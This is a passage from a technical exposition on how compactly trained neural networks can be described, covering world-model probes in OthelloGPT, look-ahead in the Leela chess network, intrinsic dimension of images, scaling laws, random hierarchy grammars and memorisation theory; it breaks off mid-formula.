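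Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board by training probes, small models that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Nonlinear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with 88% to 98% accuracy, but simpler linear probes reached only 76% to 79%. A nonlinear probe can do some computation itself, so the probe, rather than the network, might have worked out the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg removed much of this doubt by showing that linear probes were much more accurate when trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The first linear probes did worse because the network stored the board in those terms, not by colour.

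A probe can also score well even if the network does not represent the board. A record of where each disc was placed, ignoring every change of colour, is enough to tell which squares are empty and the colour of many discs. *How High Is 0.6?* compared the probes with such records and found that the case for an internal board is strongest when the probe distinguishes the player's discs from the opponent's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes further evidence for an internal board. Researchers changed the network's activity to match a board with one disc flipped, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

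The board is a very short summary of a game. Each of its 64 squares has three possible states, so it takes about 101 bits to store, and a small program could update it after each move. The network can hardly update the board one move at a time, because it has only 8 consecutive blocks and a game can have about 60 moves. Like the networks that predicted rule 54, it probably needs shortcuts.

Some researchers think that these shortcuts are a large set of separate rules. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of how the network responds to rule violations, cites a forum post titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Nikankin and colleagues also use the phrase "bag of heuristics" to describe arithmetic in language models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual neurons that follow such rules. It also summarises earlier work as showing that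 the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. The two accounts are compatible, because a network can compute a simple representation of the board in a complicated way.

The representation seems to depend more on the game than on accidents of training. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models learned very similar features of the board, whereas the networks that add modulo a prime learned different frequencies in each training run. The seven Othello models may still compute the board in different ways, even though their features are similar.

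### Looking ahead in chess

Leela receives the current board as its input, so it does not need to reconstruct it. Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network works out future moves or only recognises promising patterns. They used its output after a single pass, with the external search switched off. They kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, about 22,500 of 900,000, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

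In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If Leela finds the first move by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of that move, even though nothing has moved to h4 yet. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's activity on one square, in one layer, with its activity on a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this on the square of the third move typically had the same effect as lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Even the most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

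They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. For each position, this part computes 4,096 numbers, which determine how much information passes between each pair of squares. Setting the one number for those two squares to zero usually did more damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero. A simple probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

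This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, but the puzzles are unusual, and Jenner and colleagues did not work out the full method Leela uses. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How it did this varied a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that learned preferences can override the result of looking ahead when the network chooses a move.

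Some of Jenner and colleagues' findings suggest that the network has a shorter description than its weights. Of its 360 attention heads, which move information between squares, 22 do so along the moves of a knight, 27 along those of a bishop and 29 along those of a rook. These heads are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. An ordinary program would define the knight's move once and reuse the definition, while a network without loops needs a separate copy in each layer that uses it. The heads may differ in what they do with the information, so nobody knows how much space a shared description would save.

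### How much of a chess network people can read

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to make a newer Leela network readable as a whole. They trained two kinds of substitute layer, which describe the activity on each square using a small number of features from a list of more than 16,000 per layer. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the two kinds of layer averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons.

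Some features have an exact meaning. One is active on every square with an enemy knight and nowhere else. Tactical features are harder to interpret. One seems to mark squares where the enemy queen threatens checkmate, and that description fits 67% of the cases in which the feature is active. But the feature is active in only 10% of the cases that the description covers, so the description is too broad. Other features have no interpretation.

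In one position, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the error to a feature that detects White's own pawns. When they switched it off on one square near the white king, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn on that square had nearly the same effect, although that pawn plays no part in the checkmate. A few lines of code that try every legal move would have found the checkmate immediately, but the network, despite its size, does not reliably contain this short procedure.

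Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's top two moves in each position. The 100 most influential features for one move typically included about 13 of the 100 most influential for the other. This looks more like a collection of specialised parts than one procedure applied to each move in turn, though even a single procedure might involve different features for different pieces. The account is far more readable than the weights, but it is still long, with thousands of features per layer.

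It is uncertain how well human chess concepts fit these networks. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that many features of another chess network match familiar tactics such as forks and pins, and respond most strongly on the squares involved. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested a 270-million-parameter network for concepts such as control of the centre. They identified these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent concepts that people don't have, or familiar ones in a form that the test missed.

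*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes an earlier study in which McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in AlphaZero, which can't have copied them from human games. One was the "bishop pair", the advantage of having both bishops, which was clearest late in training. People and AlphaZero share only the rules and the need to choose a move in limited time, so these presumably make the concept useful.

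In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and kept the concepts that were new compared with human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions.

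So at least some of what AlphaZero learned from the rules can be taught with a few examples. However, the method selected concepts that were easy to teach, and the grandmasters already knew a great deal about chess, so a few examples may be enough for them but useless to a beginner. The published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares searching for such concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack. Nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's skill consists of concepts that people could learn.

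## Photographs and the dimension of image data

Photographs don't come from known rules as chess games do, but they vary in far fewer ways than their pixels would allow. This is the best argument for expecting a short description, because if a few dozen quantities determine an image with thousands of pixels, a model of such images might not have to be complicated. The difficulty of shrinking image networks below 100,000 parameters would then be due to the methods of the time rather than the complexity of the images.

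### One object, three settings

Suppose a photographer takes greyscale pictures of a plaster head, moving the camera up and down or from side to side, and also moving a lamp. Each picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, so it is one point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But two numbers for the camera and one for the lamp determine every pixel. As these three numbers change smoothly, the point moves over a curved three-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the larger space. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move along it, here three.

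The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two common reasons for believing it. The first is that every photograph has close neighbours, such as the same scene slightly brighter. The second is that randomly chosen pixels almost never form a meaningful picture. The second reason is weak, because a set can fill a tiny fraction of a space and still have as many dimensions as the space, just as a grain of sand in a room is three-dimensional.

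### Estimating dimension from neighbours

For most collections of images nobody knows the settings, so Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension from the distances between images. Doubling the radius around a point takes in twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. In many dimensions, most of the neighbours within any radius therefore lie near its outer edge, at almost the same distance. The estimate relies on this:

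1/d ≈ average of ln(T_k / T_j)

T_j is the distance from an image to its jth nearest neighbour, and the average runs over all images and all neighbours closer than the kth. An average of 1/2 indicates two dimensions, where the kth neighbour is typically about 1.65 times as far away as a closer one. An average of 1/40 indicates 40 dimensions and a typical ratio of 1.025.

| Dataset | Pixel values per image | Estimated dimension |
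|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

The ranges come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours. To check the method, Pope and colleagues used a network that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture of a dog. When they let only ten of the numbers vary, the estimates settled around ten, but this does not guarantee that the method is accurate for dimensions near 40.

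They also found that classifiers needed more training examples when the images had a higher dimension because more of the generator's numbers varied. Enlarging the images made little difference. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Models trained on artificial images of dimension 10 produced better images than models trained on images of dimension 100, with either 1,000 or 10,000 training examples.

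### Newer and higher estimates

The estimates have not proved reliable. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested eight methods on 698 pictures of a sculpted face, which varied in two camera settings and one lighting setting. The methods' estimates ranged from about 3.5 to 26. *3L-D* (2026) warns that neighbour-based methods are sensitive to noise and tend to underestimate in high dimensions.

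A newer method estimates the dimension with a diffusion model. Near the surface of natural images, the model's correction to a noisy image points straight back towards the surface. Researchers collect many such corrections, count the independent directions they cover, and subtract that count from the number of pixels. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced the method and found it more accurate than older ones on test data with known dimensions. For handwritten digits, it gives values well below the 784 pixels in each image but much higher than the 2021 estimates of 7 to 13 in the table. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) found 66 dimensions for images of the digit 1 and 120 for the digit 2. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a value of 152 for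 the digit 9.

For photographs, a single number may not exist. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, measured the dimension around individual images by adding noise and having a network remove it:

d(x, t) = (1/t) × average of ‖x − cleaned image‖²

Here x is the original image and t is the variance of the noise in each pixel. The network can remove noise that makes the picture look unnatural, but not noise that turns it into another plausible photograph. The remaining error therefore measures how many directions lead to other photographs.

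In greyscale ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, the dimension around a picture varied with the picture and the amount of noise. It was low for pictures of a small object on a blank background and close to the maximum of 4,096 for densely textured ones. At very low noise, the high values are partly built in, because the model gives every possible image some probability. But the variation extended over a wide range of noise levels, and Guth and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are too high to explain how networks learn from a realistic number of photographs.

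An estimate of a few dozen can also be meaningless. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) describes data from modular addition whose intrinsic dimension is undefined, yet the estimators return a plausible number once the data are slightly perturbed.

### From dimensions to pieces

Even if photographs did have only 30 dimensions, it would not follow that a model of them is short. Take a function on the surface, such as the probability that a picture shows a dog, and suppose that d settings between 0 and 1 determine the picture. The simplest description cuts each setting's range into intervals of width e and stores one value for each of the resulting cells. There are 1/e intervals per setting, so the number of cells is

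N = (1/e)^d

With intervals of 0.1, two settings give 100 cells and 30 settings give 10³⁰.

No cleverer code avoids this growth for functions in general. A coin flip for each cell can decide whether the function has a small bump or a small dip there. If the bumps and dips are small enough, the function never changes steeply. With N cells, the flips can produce 2^N different functions, and any code that tells them apart needs about N bits for nearly all of them.

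Smoothness reduces the cost. If the function's slope also changes gradually, each cell can hold a sloped piece instead of a flat one, and the error shrinks with the square of the width. An error of 1% then allows intervals of 0.1 rather than 0.01. With still smoother functions, cubic pieces bring the error down with the fourth power of the width, though each piece takes more numbers to describe. Leaving out constant factors, the totals are:

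| Pieces | Width for 1% error | Numbers to store, d = 2 | Numbers to store, d = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10⁶⁰ |
| Sloped | 0.1 | 300 | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Cubic | 0.32 | 100 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

SqueezeNet sorts ImageNet photographs into categories with about 1.2 million parameters. Low dimension and this degree of smoothness can't explain why so few are enough, so the function it learned must have some further structure. For example, suppose the 30 settings fall into ten groups of three, and the function is a sum of ten parts that each depend on one group. Sloped pieces then need only 10 × 1,000 × 4 = 40,000 numbers. A network might need fewer parameters for the same reason if it can process the shape of an ear separately from the background.

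One-dimensional data can also require a long description. One number gives the needle's position along the groove of a vinyl record, but the groove holds a whole album. Similarly, someone could place the 1,000 names from the earlier lookup table along a line and draw a smooth curve through their unrelated 20-bit numbers. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one but still takes about 20,000 bits to describe.

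### Dimension and the value of a larger network

The cell-counting argument also predicts how quickly a network should improve as it grows. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assumed that a network with N parameters divides the data's surface into about N regions and fits a sloped piece to each. The width of a region is then N^(−1/d). The error of a sloped piece goes with the square of the width, and the loss goes with the square of the error, so

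L(N) ∝ N^(−4/d)

L is the part of the loss that a better network could remove. The power 4/d is the scaling exponent. To halve L, a network needs about 1.4 times as many parameters when d is 2 and about 180 times as many when d is 30. Sharma and Kaplan expected the real exponent to be 4/d or higher, because some functions are simpler than the general case.

They tested this by training networks to imitate other networks with random weights and 2 to 19 inputs. They measured the dimension d in each trained network's last internal layer, which tends to keep only what matters for the task, and the exponent was very close to 4/d. They also tried the sum of two functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The measured dimension was roughly the total for both, but the exponent matched the six-input function alone, as expected if the network learned the two separately.

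Small image networks on CIFAR-10 also matched the prediction well, but they overfitted the training images, which makes the exponent harder to interpret. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the relation to the amount of training data and compares it with the measured dimension of standard image datasets.

The agreement was poor for language models. The known exponent of 0.076 implied a dimension of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. This satisfies the inequality, but their method was reliable only up to about 20 dimensions. They measured a dimension of about 7 within a single passage of 1,024 tokens.

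Later work casts doubt on whether the exponent measures a dimension of text. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) divides 2, rather than 4, by the exponent, takes the exponent from models with a better balance of size and training data, and gets a dimension of 5.7. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious surface to lie on. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two statistical properties of language, rather than a manifold, to explain why models improve with more text.

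Even where the relation holds, the exponent gives only the rate of improvement. Two tasks can have the same exponent but need networks of very different sizes to reach the same loss.

### Why a model can leave out most of an image

Photographs contain a lot of information, but most of it does not need to go into a model. Guth and colleagues estimate that their greyscale pictures hold 4.2 bits per pixel, or about 17,200 bits each, while naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits.

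Some of the remaining bits are noise from the camera. If random errors in the sensor shift each pixel to one of five equally likely brightness levels, recording the shifts takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per pixel, or about 9,500 bits for the whole picture. As with coin flips, no model can predict these bits, so the best one stores only the range of the errors, which takes a few bits. Similarly, the exact position of every blade of grass is a real feature of the scene, but memorising one lawn would barely improve a model that already represents how grass usually looks.

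All these details count as random information, which Finzi and colleagues found to far outweigh structural information in a typical dataset.

Guth and colleagues also found direct evidence that a good image model does not depend on the details of its training pictures. They trained two networks on separate sets of photographs and compared the probabilities the networks gave to the same images. The networks disagreed widely when trained on 10 or 100 pictures each, but gave almost identical probabilities when trained on 100,000 each. Networks that relied on memorised details of their own pictures would have continued to disagree. The experiment doesn't measure how many bits the shared knowledge takes up.

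Noise is another reason not to treat dimension as a measure of complexity. Pictures made of independent random pixels vary in all 4,096 directions, but their best model can be stated in one sentence: every brightness is equally likely in every pixel. The curve through the lookup table needs a much longer description, even though it has only one dimension.

### How many numbers training needs to adjust

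A more direct approach is to measure the dimension of the model. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many independent numbers training has to adjust. In their example, 1,000 numbers are split into ten groups of 100, and each group must add up to a given total. Adjusting ten numbers, one from each group, is enough to meet all ten conditions.

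For a network with D weights, they set

weights = θ₀ + P z

θ₀ is the list of random starting weights, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that start at zero. Training changes only z, so the weights can move in only d randomly chosen directions. Li and colleagues increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of an ordinary one.

| Task and network | Weights | Numbers that training had to adjust |
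|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet, SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | More than 500,000 |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

This number, unlike the dimension of the data, leads directly to a short code for the trained network. A computer can regenerate θ₀ and P from two random seeds, so storing the fully connected MNIST network takes only the seeds and 750 numbers, or 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793. Across 20 networks for the same task, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the number of values that training had to adjust varied by only a third. Most of the weights in the larger networks were therefore redundant.

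The largest network in that comparison also learned the random labels. It needed about 750 numbers for the true labels and 190,000 for the random ones, so the structure in the data made the trained network far easier to compress. However, the method gives only an upper limit on the description length, and that limit can be far too high. Encoding the random labels with 190,000 numbers at 32 bits each takes about 6 million bits, while a plain list of the 50,000 labels takes about 166,000. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the result depends on the training method and on how much extra loss one accepts. In its experiments, removing small weights and retraining the rest often achieved a low loss with fewer numbers than random directions did.

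The results for photographs are less encouraging. SqueezeNet needed more than 500,000 numbers, although the estimated dimension of ImageNet is only 26 to 43. Li and colleagues ran out of time and memory before finding a reliable value. SqueezeNet is also a small network, so it had less redundancy to remove. At the other extreme, *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) found that ten random directions were enough for networks that solve a physics equation.

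Ordinary training, which can change every weight, also seems to move the weights mainly along a few directions. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) finds this in simple networks. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) rebuilt a network of 2.2 million parameters from two to four directions in its training path and kept at least 95% of its accuracy. But these directions result from training, so no random seed can regenerate them. Each is a list of 2.2 million numbers, so storing two takes more space than storing the network.

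### Do trained networks share their directions?

Storing learned directions would be worthwhile if many networks used the same ones. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks of the same design do, even when they learn different tasks from different data. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 image transformers and 500 small add-ons for fine-tuning a language model. For each layer of the image transformers, they found 16 directions that captured most of the variation between models.

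They then used the shared directions to rebuild five image transformers that had not contributed to them. Average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. Excluding the first and last layers, storing all 500 models as the shared directions plus a short list of coefficients per model cut storage by a factor of 100. Training a new model within the shared directions meant adjusting about 10,000 numbers instead of 86 million. This lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 90.1% on a set of flower photographs, but by less than three percentage points on four other datasets.

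The saving is real for a large collection, but it is weaker evidence about how much information a network needs to handle photographs. Each rebuilt network includes an average over the whole collection, and in one version of the method this average is a full-sized matrix for each layer. If the models began as copies of the same trained network, the average could contain much of the information they learned in training. The 50 language models in the study did begin that way, since they are all fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B.

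A fairer test used nine image networks trained from scratch on different datasets. The networks averaged 77.9% accuracy when rebuilt from shared directions, compared with 81.0% originally. Kaushik and colleagues consider nine models too few for a good estimate of the shared directions, and have not proved that such directions must exist. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating trained weights as a kind of data, calls the finding preliminary.

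Other work suggests that a model's weights depend heavily on how it was trained. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared several methods of training a language model to reason. Some changed the weights in nearly the same directions, but one that trains on pairs of better and worse answers changed them in largely different directions.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 15 small networks on addition modulo 97 from different random starts. The main directions in the networks' weights overlapped no more than random directions would. Yet when one network's last layer was applied to another's internal activity, it gave 96% accuracy after a suitable rotation, compared with 1% without it. At least for this task, the data determined the representation except for its orientation, which depended on the random start, so a description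 of what the data require could leave the orientation out.

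## Artificial data with a hidden grammar or many rare categories

Researchers can write down the structure of data they construct themselves and count its bits, which nobody can do for the structure that lets a network as small as SqueezeNet recognise photographs. Two such constructions lead to opposite conclusions about how long a model has to be. In the "random hierarchy model", a small set of arbitrary rules generates a huge number of strings, and a network can learn the rules from a small sample. In a population with many rare categories, an accurate learner has to store a large share of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

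### A grammar of random rules

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, wanted artificial data with the layered structure of pictures and sentences. A picture may contain a face, the face contains eyes and a mouth, and these consist of edges. In their model, each class expands into a group of symbols, each symbol expands into a group of lower-level symbols, and so on. Five numbers define a dataset:

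| Number | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| n | Classes | 16 |
| v | Symbols at each level | 16 |
| m | Ways to expand each class or symbol | 4 |
| s | Symbols in each expansion | 2 |
| L | Levels of rules | 3 |

A program picks the rules at random, with the restriction that two different symbols never share an expansion. It then makes a string by starting from a class and choosing one of the four available rules at each step. If the letters A to P stand for the 16 symbols at every level, a string might develop like this:

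```
class              7
level 3         D     K
level 2       F   B  A   N
level 1       CC PE  GA LD
```

The network receives only the bottom line, CCPEGALD, and has to name the class.

The program made seven choices to produce this string: one for the class, two for D and K, and four for F, B, A and N. Each class therefore has 4⁷ = 16,384 strings, and the 16 classes have 262,144 in total. A table listing every string's class would need more than a million bits for the class labels alone.

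The grammar is much shorter. It has three levels, each with 16 × 4 = 64 rules, for a total of 192. Each rule specifies two symbols out of 16, which takes 8 bits, so the whole list takes 1,536 bits. A more efficient code can save a little, because no pair appears twice at the same level and the order of a symbol's four expansions doesn't matter, but it still needs about 1,280 bits. The rules are as arbitrary as the unrelated numbers in a lookup table, so a good model has to store them. They take up little space because each one helps to produce thousands of strings.

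This remains true for much larger grammars. A grammar with 10,000 classes, ten levels, 10,000 symbols per level and four expansions per symbol has 400,000 rules of about 27 bits each, or 1.3 megabytes in total. Its strings would be 1,024 symbols long, and each class would have 4¹⁰²³ of them.

### Finding the rules by counting

The network isn't shown the upper levels, so it has to infer them. Suppose F can expand into CC, EB, NA or OJ. Replacing CC with EB at the start of a string never changes the class, so the two pairs are synonyms and appear equally often in each class. Pairs that come from different symbols usually have different frequencies in each class. A learner can therefore find the synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs in each class.

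The counts have to be accurate enough to show the differences. For a given position, Cagnetta and colleagues compare the typical size of the differences with the random error in the counts from P training examples:

difference ≈ (m^L / mv)^(−1/2)

random error ≈ (P / nmv)^(−1/2)

The two are equal when P = n·m^L, which is 16 × 4³ = 1,024 in the example, or 0.4% of the strings. At each position, 4³ = 64 routes lead from each class to the 64 possible pairs. That averages one route per pair, but some pairs have two or three and others have none. With 1,024 examples, each combination of class and pair occurs about once on average, just enough for these differences to start to show.

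Once a network treats synonyms alike, it can in effect replace each pair with a single symbol. The string shrinks from eight symbols to four, then to two, and finally to the class.

Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. Networks with more layers than the grammar needed about n·m^L examples to bring their error below a tenth of the error from guessing. At the same number of examples, their internal activity stopped changing when a synonym replaced a pair. Each level's synonyms became interchangeable one layer after those of the level below. Two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible strings, which quickly becomes impossible to supply as strings get longer. In 2026, Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that, under mild conditions, a deep convolutional network can learn these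 grammars efficiently through training.

The experiments did not measure how far the trained networks could be compressed. Cagnetta and colleagues chose networks so wide that adding neurons no longer helped, so the 1,536 bits are how much information the task requires, not how much the networks contained.

### A short grammar that networks can't learn

Training can fail to find a rule even when the rule has a short description. Cagnetta and colleagues also built grammars in which every pair is equally common in every class, at every level. These grammars have as many rules as before, but counting pairs gives no information about the class. Deep networks trained on more than 90% of all the strings still performed close to chance. With two symbols, two classes and two expansions, the task becomes a parity problem, in which the network must decide whether the number of 1s is odd or even. This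 rule can be described in one sentence, but networks trained by gradient descent can't learn it efficiently.

A network that fits its training strings but does no better than chance on new ones has presumably memorised the training strings, and its weights would then hold far more information than the grammar. As with the networks trained on rule 54, a simple source can produce a model with a long description, here because the training method depends on correlations between small parts of the input and the answer.

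Where the correlations exist, networks can succeed even when the data lack the properties that the manifold hypothesis attributes to photographs. In some of the grammars, every possible string belongs to a class, so the data fill the whole space. Changing one symbol can change the class, so the function isn't smooth. A grammar is therefore an alternative explanation for why image networks can be so small. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that if CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, had three levels and 5 to 15 expansions per symbol, a network would need between 1,000 and 30,000 examples to learn it. Real networks need a comparable number. But the agreement is weak evidence, because Cagnetta and colleagues chose those values only because they seemed reasonable, and no one has found such a grammar in the photographs.

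### Looking for a grammar in real text

The comparison between a correlation and its random error also works on natural text. Words that are close together predict each other better than words that are far apart. If the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), and the random error from P tokens of text is about 1/√P, then a model can detect correlations up to a distance of about

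n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* measured β as 0.88 in TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and as 0.94 in Wikipedia articles. By this formula, ten times as much text lets a model use a context about 3.7 times as long for the stories and 3.4 times as long for Wikipedia. The paper also measured how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. From the two measurements, it predicts that the part of the loss that more text can remove falls as P^(−0.185) for the stories and P^(−0.141) for Wikipedia. Transformers trained from scratch on these texts improved at about these rates.

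This suggests that a model learns more structure from more text, at least over the few tens of tokens the experiments covered. It doesn't prove that the structure is a grammar of reusable rules. A hidden hierarchy would produce correlations that fade in this way, but the prediction depends only on the two measured rates, whatever causes them.

A more direct test is to build a tree structure into the model. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built models that merge neighbouring tokens step by step and learn from text what each merged unit should represent. On TinyStories, they came close to the estimated minimum loss for contexts of up to about eight tokens, but with contexts of up to 32 tokens they fell behind deep transformers with the same number of parameters. Das and colleagues suspect that better training could close some of the gap.

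The tree models don't identify a particular grammar either. Seven differently shaped trees reached nearly the same overall loss. When many shapes were available to a model, it mostly used a few of them, but which ones depended on the random seed. Since the tree models were as large as the transformers, their success over short distances isn't evidence that a short list of rules can produce English.

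Another approach compares random grammars with the statistics of whole languages. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) derives how many distinct rules a text should use, given its length and the size of its underlying grammar. It then estimates the theory's parameters for real languages from two regularities, Heaps' law and Zipf's law. Heaps' law describes how new words keep appearing as a text gets longer. Zipf's law says that the frequency of the ith most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i, so a few words are very common and many are rare.

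The random hierarchy model has no such rare items. In 1,024 strings from the example grammar, each rule appears between 16 and 64 times on average, depending on its level, so a learner can ignore anything that appears only once.

### Categories that appear once

When items are rare, a learner can't safely ignore what it has seen only once. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asked why image networks often fit nearly all of their training labels, including wrong ones, while making many mistakes on new pictures. He argued that fitting the training labels this closely can be necessary for the best accuracy, although statisticians traditionally saw it as a fault.

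Suppose a learner has to say whether an insect bites, and knowing this about one species doesn't help with any other. Half of all sightings come from 500 uncommon species, each accounting for one sighting in a thousand. The other half come from 500,000 very rare species, each accounting for one in a million. The learner trains on 1,000 sightings.

About 184 of the uncommon species will appear exactly once, and so will about 500 of the very rare ones. The 184 account for 18.4% of future sightings. If the learner didn't remember them, it would guess and be wrong half the time, so remembering them reduces error by about 9 percentage points. Remembering the other 500 reduces error by only about 0.025 points. But one sighting is not enough to tell an uncommon species from a very rare one, so the learner has to remember all 684 to get the larger reduction.

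Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not doing so:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (number of categories seen once that the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a category, and E is the average over categories. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a category that has appeared exactly once, which is about 0.00027 for the insects. A learner that guesses on all 684 species gets about 342 of them wrong, and 342 × 0.00027 again gives about 9 percentage points.

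Under Zipf's law, with 50,000 categories and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones in their category, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses the labels of these single-example categories gets them wrong nine times in ten. Its overall error is then about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47) above the lowest possible error of 15%.

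The argument depends on many categories having a frequency near 1/n. If 50 common species accounted for half of the insect sightings, each would appear about ten times in the training data. Nearly every species seen once would then be very rare, and the learner could ignore them all with almost no loss of accuracy.

Feldman also shows why a learner may have to memorise wrong labels. If a category appears only once in the training data, and its label is more likely to be right than any other, the learner does best by fitting that label. Some of these labels will be wrong, and the learner has no way to distinguish them from the correct ones.

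The two-part code seems to lead to a different choice, because storing a fact that occurs only once in the data doesn't shorten the total description. Feldman's learner stores the fact because it might help with new data. The length of a model therefore depends partly on whether it is meant to describe its training data or predict new data.

### Evidence from real networks

Feldman defines how strongly a network has memorised a training example's label as the probability that it gives the example that label after training on all the data, minus the probability that it does so after training on everything except that example. Averaged over all training examples, this difference is almost exactly the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A network that correctly labels 100% of its training pictures and 80% of new ones has an average memorisation of about 20 percentage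 points.

Some of this memorisation is useful. Feldman reports that in later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang, networks trained without the memorised examples were significantly less accurate. Feldman and Zhang also found many pairs of similar, unusual pictures, one in the training data and one in the test data, where the network usually classified the test picture correctly only if it had trained on the other. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks.

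Networks trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained network, provide similar evidence. In one comparison that Feldman cites, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The mistakes tend to be on unusual examples, as the theory predicts. But private training also interferes with learning in other ways, so reduced memorization may not explain the whole loss of accuracy.

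The labels take up little space. In the Zipf example, 17% of 50,000 examples is 8,500 labels, which at about 3.3 bits each add up to about 28,000 bits. An image or a document contains far more information than its label, but Feldman's theorem doesn't show that a model has to store any of that extra information.

### Storing whole examples

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that for some tasks it does. For these tasks, any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy satisfies

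I(X; M | P) ≥ c·n·d

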